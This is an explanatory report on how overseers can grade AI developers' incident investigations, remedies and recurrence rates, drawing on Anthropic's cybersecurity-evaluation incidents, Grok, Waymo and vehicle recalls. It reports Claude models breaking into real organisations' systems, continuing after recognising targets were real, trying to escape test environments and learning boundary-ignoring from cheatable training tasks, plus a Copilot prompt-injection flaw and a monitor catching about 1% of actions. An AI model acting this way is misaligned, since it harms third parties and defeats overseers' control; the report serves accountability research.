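Alder's engineers blamed a missing database field and a release process that tested only adult medicines. They could also have blamed the chatbot's design, which let it give a dose even when it couldn't tell whether a leaflet was for adults or children. The father would not have got the wrong dose if any one of these three conditions had been absent, so there is no single right answer to what the root cause was.

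In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) criticise how hospitals use the method, which they borrowed from other high-risk industries. They argue that the name encourages investigators to look for one cause, or a few, when most accidents have many that interact. They also warn that politics inside an organisation can affect what an investigation concludes.

AI failures can have joint causes that are even harder to separate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training that each looked beneficial when tested alone, and it concluded that together they may have caused the sycophancy. An investigator who tested the changes one at a time might have ruled out all of them.

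The other difficulty is knowing where to stop. A popular method, the "five whys", keeps asking why until it reaches something fundamental:

- The chatbot gave a wrong dose because it read the wrong leaflet.
- It read the wrong leaflet because an update had removed a database field.
- The update went live because the tests covered only adult medicines.
- The tests covered only adult medicines because the team had two days to write them.
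- The team had two days because managers had promised the pharmacies a release date.

An engineer who stops at the third answer adds a test, while one who reaches the fifth may tell the managers to stop promising dates, which is much less comfortable to write in a report. The method has no rule for where to stop, so investigators can stop at a cause that is easy to fix or that is somebody else's responsibility. A single chain of answers also leaves out the chatbot's design, which was just as necessary for the failure as the missing test.

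The Task Force expects an investigation to find several causes and warns against ending it too early. It suggests stopping when removing the causes found so far would correct about 80% of the effects. An overseer can check, at least roughly, whether a developer has reached that point. But if the remaining 20% includes the worst injuries, the developer should keep investigating.

The Task Force also counts a failure to act as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act, whether from a procedure, a regulation or a reasonable expectation. This stops investigators from listing every action that nobody took. But AI developers have few established standards, so a developer could use the rule to dismiss most of its own omissions. An overseer would have to rely heavily on what was reasonable to expect of the developer.

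A grader should ask whether the developer tested its explanation by experiment, whether the explanation fits cases found later, and whether the remedies match it, rather than whether the developer found *the* root cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided an unusual amount of evidence on all three questions in 2026.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

In four incidents, Claude models doing simulated hacking exercises reached the internet through a misconfiguration and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Device makers would call this search preventive action at first, and corrective action from the next day, when Anthropic found that its own models had done something similar.

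Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three incidents found in a search of about 141,000 test runs. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The report also listed other contributing conditions: nobody had properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs in real time, and the instructions didn't limit where the models could look.

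On 9 September, Anthropic reported the fourth incident and changed its explanation. It now said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it called biased reasoning, and had recklessly taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because its only evidence was what the models had said. It looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one.

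If the models attacked real systems only because they thought the systems were fake, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this explanation by altering that evidence and rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 was the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. In reruns of one decision point, stronger evidence that it was on the real internet made it say so about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. It abandoned its plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns. A mistaken belief that it was not on the real internet therefore explains at most part of Mythos 5's behavior.

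Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another incident, had already recognised that its target was a real company. In the reruns it still interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice saying access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently lacked a reason to doubt that it had permission, so the two models did similar things for different reasons.

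Such experiments are much better evidence than asking a model why it did something, but Anthropic acknowledges that they have weaknesses. The reruns started in the middle of an attack, so a model may have continued partly because it could see its earlier actions. Anthropic also relied on other AI models to classify most of the results.

The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that included it. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

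All four incidents took place in environments built by the same outside partner, where the internet connection should have been closed. This fits the original, operational explanation well. The biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5 can't explain the fourth incident, because the model involved never described its surroundings as simulated. That model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping.

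A case outside Anthropic supports the opposite conclusion. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain those actions, but recklessness in the model can.

Anthropic's incidents most plausibly required two failures. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and they also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they had good reason to doubt what they were doing. The July explanation described one of these failures accurately and understated the other.

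Anthropic found mild versions of the models' biased reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding them. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few impossible tasks that earned the model a reward only for accepting that they were impossible. It chose the other version because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now calls leaving the exercises out "a mistake" that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

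A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with more exercises of this kind. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But the experiment used a broader set of exercises than the few Anthropic had left out, so it doesn't show that those few would have prevented the incident.

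Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, teach models to ignore boundaries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This is good evidence that cheating in training *can* cause such behaviour, but Anthropic describes its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour as a hypothesis.

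The same account includes an organisational cause that would be easy to leave out. Automated checks had flagged some of the flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is making warnings harder to dismiss.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Anthropic could run these experiments because it had the models and complete transcripts. An outside investigator usually has neither. Ezell and colleagues work out what one would need, by sorting the possible causes of an incident with an AI agent into three kinds:

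- System factors are choices in training and design, such as the data, the standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors are conditions in the particular case, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

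To test for system factors, an investigator needs records of what the developer changed between versions. To test for contextual factors, they need the agent's inputs and details of its tools, including what the tools let the agent access and any errors they produced. For cognitive errors, the most useful evidence is the agent's step-by-step reasoning, although Ezell and colleagues caution that this does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. To rerun the incident, the investigator also needs access to the same model version with the same settings.

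The public rarely gets enough information to tell whether a developer found the root cause of a failure. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker's email make it reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Outsiders can't judge whether the fix was adequate without knowing which of these was the cause.

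A developer must also keep its records long enough to investigate failures it discovers late. Anthropic found the January incident in August. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic keeps customers' conversations for only 30 days by default, to protect privacy. If it had deleted its test transcripts on the same schedule, nobody could have found or investigated the fourth incident. An overseer can ask about retention before anything goes wrong, and should mark a developer down if it keeps too little to diagnose its failures.

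Outside access also matters, because a developer has a stake in what an investigation finds. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic provides transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says the two can extend it.

### Strong and weak remedies

Finding the right cause achieves little if the developer chooses a weak remedy. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 investigations of serious events at an American academic hospital over eight years. Investigators had proposed 731 remedies across 106 of them. The most common were training (20.0%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders to follow existing policy (15.2%), and the same types of event kept happening.

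Patient-safety specialists regard training and reminders as weak remedies. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) ranks remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. A connector that won't fit the wrong tube is strong because it works even when a nurse is exhausted. A checklist is intermediate, and a warning label, new policy or training session is weak. The Task Force likewise warns device makers that rewriting a procedure and retraining staff may not be enough.

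Kellogg and colleagues studied one hospital and counted proposals, so they did not show that stronger remedies would have prevented the repeats. The ranking relies mostly on engineering experience, but it is still a sensible guide and applies to AI with one important change. Retraining a model is a considerably stronger remedy than retraining staff, because it changes the product itself, while retraining a nurse leaves the equipment as dangerous as before.

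A remedy for an AI failure is stronger the less it depends on the model behaving well or on a monitor detecting misbehavior. Anthropic's measures and experiments suggest roughly this ranking.

| Remedy | Strength | Reason | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Strong | It works whatever the model tries to do, provided that somebody checks it | The tests relied mainly on one barrier, which was open |
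| Changing training | Intermediate | It can remove a cause everywhere the model runs, but usually makes a failure rarer instead of impossible | More exercises on impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning but didn't end it |
| Adding a filter or monitor | Intermediate | It stops only what it recognises | New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions |
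| Editing a prompt | Weak | The model has to follow it | A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time at once, but 40% of the time three steps later |

Pausing work is containment and doesn't fit into the ranking, because it is completely effective while it lasts but does nothing about the cause. Anthropic, for example, paused its outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them once it had new rules in place.

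A weak remedy can still be the right one for a particular cause. An instruction from the operator completely stopped the failure in Opus 4.7, because the cause was an unfounded assumption about permission. Prompts are also easy to change. A grader should object only when a developer relies on a prompt alone to prevent a dangerous failure.

Anthropic's remedies match most of the causes it identified. Its partners must now cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and monitor each run live. They must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. For its own models, Anthropic is repairing or removing flawed training tasks and adding exercises that reward stopping. The clearest gap is that Anthropic's list of 31 August includes no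 step to make sure that a model can stop, even though the command failed when the model in the fourth incident tried to give up.

It is harder to say whether the changes to training have worked. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Most of this fall comes from how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. The four models numbered 4.6 to 4.8 scored between 21% and 39%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%, so on this test the newer models are about as safe as several others that Anthropic had already made.

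The newer models look better in a second test, which measured how often each model tried to get out of its simulated test environment. The 4.6 to 4.8 models did so in 35% to 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but Opus 5 in only 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Both tests used an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Whenever the newer models did severe harm in the first test, they had correctly said that their surroundings were fake.

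### Scoring a revised explanation

A developer that changes its explanation admits that the first one was wrong or incomplete. If an overseer deducts marks for that, the developer will learn to defend its first explanation or to publish nothing until it is certain. But if the overseer never penalizes revisions, a developer can publish a flattering explanation while journalists are paying attention and correct it after they stop.

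An overseer can avoid both problems by grading the two reports on different things. It should grade the first on whether it states the facts accurately and makes clear what the developer has not yet tested, and the final one on its evidence. The European Commission's draft form for reporting serious incidents takes this approach, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. It requires only a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report.

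Anthropic's July report was accurate about the misconfiguration and said that it reflected the company's current understanding. But it stated as fact what the models had believed, and some of its own evidence fitted the explanation badly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and did not stop for that reason in any of them. The report also described as encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised where it was, though it said that more testing was needed. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time, so its good behaviour in July had been mostly luck.

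A developer that honestly reports finding no single cause deserves more credit than one that offers a confident guess, or developers will always offer a guess. It deserves somewhat less than one that found the cause and proved it, because its users are less well protected. An overseer could use a scale like this one:

| The developer's account | Marks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| It tested its explanation, which fits later cases, and its remedies match | 9–10 |
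| It found no single cause, but tested several and added barriers that work whichever is right | 6–8 |
| It gave a plausible explanation that it had not tested | 3–5 |
| It gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts | 0–2 |

On this scale, Anthropic's July report would score about 3 and its September report 7 or 8. The barriers justify the September report's higher score. A developer that doesn't know why its model tries to reach the internet can still cut the connection, and it should not restart risky work until it has. Birch, which blocked one answer and did not investigate further, would get no points.

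An overseer could also ask developers how confident they are in their explanation, and score the answers with a rule that minimizes their expected penalty when they report their true confidence. Under one such rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the explanation proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that the missing field explains all the wrong doses. Its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if it reports 60%, but 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

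The rule works only if later evidence shows whether the explanation was right. For Alder, a wrong dose of a medicine whose database field was intact would show that Alder had missed a cause. For Anthropic's incidents, METR's investigation may be the best check, and an overseer should treat any grade for the September report as provisional until METR has finished.

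## Whether the failure comes back

A developer can name a plausible cause, choose a sensible remedy and still be wrong. The clearest sign of this is that the failure returns, as it did for OpenAI two days after its first repair in July 2026.

Outsiders can often see a second failure without reading the developer's files, so recurrence should be the easiest measure for them to use. But it is hard to decide whether the second failure is the same as the first.

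### When two failures are the same

Suppose Alder restores the missing database field, adds its test on children's medicines and turns dosage answers back on. Over the next year its chatbot fails three more times:

- An update removes the same field from the leaflets for cough medicines, and a parent gets an adult dose.
- A mother types her son's weight in pounds, the chatbot treats it as kilograms, and the dose is again too high.
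- The chatbot tells a pregnant customer that an unsafe medicine is fine, because nobody tested the latest update on questions about pregnancy.

An overseer who compares symptoms would count the cough medicine and the weight as repeats. One who compares causes would count only the cough medicine. One who compares neglected processes would count the cough medicine and the pregnancy answer, because both passed release tests that had gaps.

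Parents care about symptoms and outsiders can observe them, but comparing symptoms penalises Alder for faults unrelated to its repair. Comparing causes is fairer, but the developer usually decides how to describe the cause. If Alder had blamed "a missing field in the fever syrup leaflet", almost any later failure would look new. Comparing processes can reveal deeper neglect, but a process as broad as "testing" would cover nearly every failure any developer has.

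A workable rule is to count the second failure as a recurrence if it would have been prevented had the developer properly carried out the remedy it promised, or the one a competent developer would have chosen. The cough medicine clearly qualifies, because the new test should have caught it. The pregnancy answer probably does too, since engineers who had just learnt that their tests covered only typical adults had good reason to think of other customers. The mix-up over pounds doesn't qualify, because neither remedy would have prevented it.

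Graders will sometimes disagree about what a competent developer would have done, especially with hindsight. An overseer could reduce the disagreement by asking developers to write down, when they close a case, which future failures the remedy should prevent. Alder might list "adult doses given for children because leaflet data was missing". Birch, which blocked one answer, could honestly promise only that its chatbot won't give that answer again, which would show the overseer how little it had fixed.

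### Four failures of Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had several public failures in quick succession. In February 2025, users found that its standing instructions included an order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without approval.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the instructions, The Decoder (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process, and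 it promised further checks. It also promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported.

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a code update that had brought back old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. In early 2026 Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request, and this time the explanation was weak safeguards.

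| Later failure | Same symptom as the previous one? | Same stated cause? | Same neglected process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Partly: slanted political answers | Yes | Yes: control over who can change the instructions |
| July 2025 | Partly: offensive political posts | No | Arguably: checking changes before they go live |
| Early 2026 | No: images instead of posts | No | Only if "testing before release" counts as one process |

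The May failure is a clear recurrence. If xAI's explanation is right, an employee changed Grok's instructions without approval in February, and an employee could still do so three months later. The July failure had a different stated cause, but proper review might have caught the old instructions, and round-the-clock monitoring should have limited the damage. By xAI's account, the faulty code was live for 16 hours. The images of 2026 do not count as a recurrence.

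They were still a serious failure, and probably the most harmful of the four. A developer that fails in a new way every few months would score well on recurrence alone, which is one reason to count failures too. The table also relies on xAI's stated causes, which outsiders mostly can't check.

### What US carmakers must do about defects

American vehicle regulators have decades of experience with repairs that don't work. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the owner, and tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired. If NHTSA suspects that the repair doesn't work, it can open a "recall query", which may lead to a new or wider recall.

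The five days run from the manufacturer's decision that a safety defect exists, so a slow decision delays the deadline. NHTSA can penalise a manufacturer that should have decided sooner. In July 2020 the agency contacted Ford about complaints of failing rearview cameras, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. Ford gave the agency data showing high failure rates for several 2020 models in August and recalled more than 620,000 vehicles in September. About a year later NHTSA began to investigate whether Ford had acted quickly enough.

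The investigation ended in November 2024 with a settlement called a consent order and a penalty of $165 million, the second largest in NHTSA's history. The penalty was for recalling the cars too slowly and giving the agency inaccurate or incomplete information, not for the faulty cameras. Ford disputed the findings. NHTSA required $65 million at once, deferred $55 million, and tied the other $45 million to required improvements, including a laboratory for testing electronics and a system for tracing parts to individual vehicles. An independent overseer monitors the company for at least three years.

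The order also deals with recurrence. Ford had to review every recall of the previous three years, check that each had covered all the affected vehicles, and file new recalls where they had not. In 2025 it issued more than 100 recalls, and no carmaker had previously issued more than 77 in a year. Ford's cars may have got worse, but the review would also be expected to lead to new recalls.

In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and a quarter to a third of the cars typically never get the repair. Regulators therefore watch the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that the manufacturer has repaired. The robotaxi company Waymo owns all its cars and can reach 100% in days, as can an AI developer whose model runs on its own servers. For these companies, the completion rate is almost no evidence of whether the repair worked.

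### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why the company's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. Their software had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo was blocking the school bus, and moved the car.

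The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, the company decided on 30 October to send out an urgent update, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. The five-day reporting period began only on 2 December, when Waymo's safety board decided on a recall after the repair was already complete.

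Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked by email whether Waymo had fixed the software and would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The email mentions 19 documented incidents. Waymo declined to suspend its service.

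By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

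The symptom was the same as in September, but the stated cause was different, because the updated software had kept the car still until a person gave it wrong information. Waymo's update could not have prevented that, but a competent developer with 12 citations for cars that stopped and then moved off would probably have checked everything that can make a stopped car move, including its own staff. The incident should therefore count as a recurrence, though it is weaker evidence of a bad repair than a fault in the updated software would have been.

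NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. How much this shows about the repair depends on the dates the data cover, which NHTSA has not given. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If the data run to November 2026, they include about forty weeks of school after the repair. In that case, about 80% of incidents would come after the repair even if it did nothing, and a bare majority would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by more than three-quarters. If the data stop in January 2026, the same majority would mean that the repair achieved almost nothing.

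NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo responded to the news by saying it had received no citations since March. To tell how well the fix worked, an overseer would need the date of each incident, the miles driven and the software version.

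### Waymo on the freeways

A second Waymo failure more clearly came back. The first two rows below are based on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last is based on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drive past closure signs into planned freeway construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to spot and respond to closures |
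| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving, decides on a recall, begins to return to freeways on 25 June and finishes updating its cars on 29 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven events involving closed freeway lanes | Waymo stops freeway trips nationwide and recalls all 4,488 cars, with no final repair yet |

Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It said the June update addressed both problems. The autumn events are therefore recurrences unless Waymo can show that they had another cause. None of the eleven events led to a collision or an injury.

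California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways in mid-November, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, acting on a repeated symptom without waiting for a diagnosis. That was the right standard for deciding on containment, because construction workers are in the same danger whatever the cause. Judging whether Waymo diagnosed the problem badly in June, however, requires knowing the cause.

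An overseer who graded the June repair at the end of September might well have called it a success. More than three months had passed since Waymo returned to the freeways, and the new recall counts only events from 1 October onward.

In the freeway case, Waymo at least stopped the risky activity each time before it knew the cause, whereas with the school buses it relied on the repair and kept driving at school times.

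### Whether companies learn from recalls

If a repair programme works, a company should have fewer problems after a recall. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee tested this in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), using recalls by carmakers that sold cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. They compared recalls that companies began voluntarily with those that the regulator forced. Companies learned more from voluntary recalls, as measured by how many forced recalls they had later. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to companies responding more superficially when they are forced to act.

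Their measure allows another explanation. A company that gets used to recalling cars voluntarily will have fewer forced recalls because it acts before the regulator does, even if its cars are no better. It would have improved how it responds to failures, but not necessarily how often they happen.

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) measured harm more directly in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. They followed 27 car makes from 1995 to 2011 and found that makes with larger recalls went on to have fewer recalls and fewer injuries. Improved reliability explained part of the effect. Luck could also explain some of it, because a make that has an unusually bad year will tend to have a more typical one next, even if its engineers change nothing.

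Both studies suggest that a recall is often the start of an improvement, so an overseer shouldn't treat it only as a mark against the company. They also suggest that voluntary action deserves more credit than forced action, though the distinction isn't always clear. Waymo's school-bus recall was formally voluntary, but the company decided on it more than six weeks after NHTSA opened an investigation.

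### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Software vendors have a similar problem with security patches. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero reviewed the 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2022 before the vendor had a patch. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of flaws exploited in 2021. Over the whole year, 17 of 41 were variants, a slightly lower share.

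Some vendors had blocked the route one attack took without removing the underlying flaw, which counts as a correction but not a corrective action. Others had repaired a flaw properly and later undone the repair. Engineers completely fixed a flaw in Apple's Safari browser in 2013, brought it back in 2016 while reorganising the code, and had to fix it again in January 2022 because attackers were using it.

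The share of all patches that fail could be far smaller than 40% or 50%, because Stone started from the flaws that attackers used. Attackers have good reason to look near old patches, which show them where a product has been weak. But an AI developer whose users are trying to get round its safeguards faces the same kind of search, so its incomplete repairs are also likely to be found.

One of Anthropic's repairs went wrong without an attacker being involved. The company's September 2025 postmortem describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. One began with a problem engineers had noticed in December 2024. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and chooses among the likeliest. On one type of chip, the system occasionally dropped the likeliest token. Anthropic added a workaround, and the problem went away.

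In August 2025 engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in how precisely different parts of the system stored numbers, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under certain conditions that method returned completely wrong results. The bug was hard to reproduce because unrelated changes, such as turning on debugging tools, could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

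For eight months, anyone grading the December repair would have seen no recurrence. Users benefited, but the workaround was preventing the failure, and the developer had not correctly diagnosed the cause. A grader should therefore ask a developer whether it has removed the cause or is still suppressing the symptom. Suppressing the symptom is acceptable if the developer knows it is doing so and tests carefully before removing the workaround.

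### Turning recurrence into a rate

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TSGuard*, calculate a recurrence rate for about 1,300 incidents on the Microsoft Azure cloud service between April 2023 and March 2024. The incidents were breakdowns in the machines and software that customers used for AI, not harmful answers. The formula is:

recurrence rate = total incidents in a category ÷ distinct types of fault in that category

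The rate was 8.78 for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), so each distinct fault occurred almost nine times on average during the year. It was 3.15 for networking, 2.34 for system software, 1.86 for customers' own applications and 1.12 for the frameworks used to build AI models. The lowest possible rate is 1, when no fault occurs twice.

Yang and colleagues attribute the high figure for GPUs to the size of the clusters, where thousands of connected devices break in the same ways. Ordinary software errors, they say, tend to stop once someone patches the code. So a high rate can reflect worn hardware as much as poor repair. In one of their examples, though, the repair was at fault. Rebooting a customer's machine cleared an error that looked like a broken GPU, but the error returned when the customer resumed training a model. The cause was a mismatch between two versions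 of a driver (the software that controls the chip).

The formula is simple enough for any developer to use, but it has two weaknesses as a grade. The rate depends on how finely the developer divides the faults. If Alder's missing field led to twelve wrong doses of four medicines, the rate is 12 if Alder records one fault and 3 if it records one per medicine. The formula also doesn't distinguish failures that came before a repair from those that came after. All twelve wrong doses could have happened in a single day, before anyone could fix the fault.

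A better rate for an overseer would be the share of causes declared fixed that produced another failure within a set amount of use, such as the next million conversations. If Alder declares 20 causes fixed and two return, its rate is 10%, and if Birch declares five fixed and two return, its rate is 40%. Birch could avoid a bad score by never declaring anything fixed, so the overseer should also include every cause that a developer has known about for more than perhaps 90 days.

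### How many clean runs are enough

A failure that hasn't come back yet may simply not have had enough chances. Suppose a chatbot fails with probability *p* each time it answers a question, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of *n* answers in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

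(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is a rounded value of 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

Alder's check of 500 questions after each update can therefore show only that the chatbot gets fewer than about 1 in 167 of them wrong. If it still gave a wrong dose in one of every 10,000 such answers, it would pass the check 95% of the time. The number of runs needed also rises quickly if there are any failures. With one failure, a developer needs about 474,000 runs to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

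The runs have to resemble real use and differ from each other, so asking the same 500 questions 600 times does not count as 300,000 runs. Alder also needs more runs if some failures go unnoticed. If an automated checker catches only 70% of wrong doses, Alder needs about 430,000 clean runs instead of 300,000.

A developer that understands the cause of a failure needs far fewer test runs. Suppose the failure can happen only in questions about children's doses, which make up 1% of conversations. A rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations is then 1 in 1,000 among those questions, so 3,000 clean runs on them are enough. This works only if the diagnosis is right, because a test aimed at the wrong cause can keep passing while the failure remains.

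The rule also applies to Waymo's reply about citations. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 known citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At the same weekly mileage, the cars would have driven 42 million miles without a citation in the roughly 21 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026. The rate is therefore probably below one in 14 million miles, less than a tenth of what it was.

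That would be a large improvement, but it is measured in citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, as happened in the first known case in September 2025. Some of the fall could come from districts and police issuing fewer tickets, and Waymo's statement doesn't include the number of incidents its own monitoring recorded.

### Why a new version restarts the test

This arithmetic applies to one version of a system. By July 2025 Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles. The features that made cars move out of a bus's way already existed, but the dangerous behaviour appeared only with the August release, which changed a different part of the software. None of the earlier miles were evidence about how the old features would work with the new predictions.

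The problem is worse for language models, because engineers can't identify the part of a model that holds a particular repair. Retraining a model to write better poetry might change how it answers questions about medicine. Developers also replace models often. If Alder updates its chatbot every fortnight, each version handles about 384,000 of the year's ten million conversations, just enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. A developer with a tenth of Alder's customers and the same update schedule could not show this from ordinary use, however good its repairs were.

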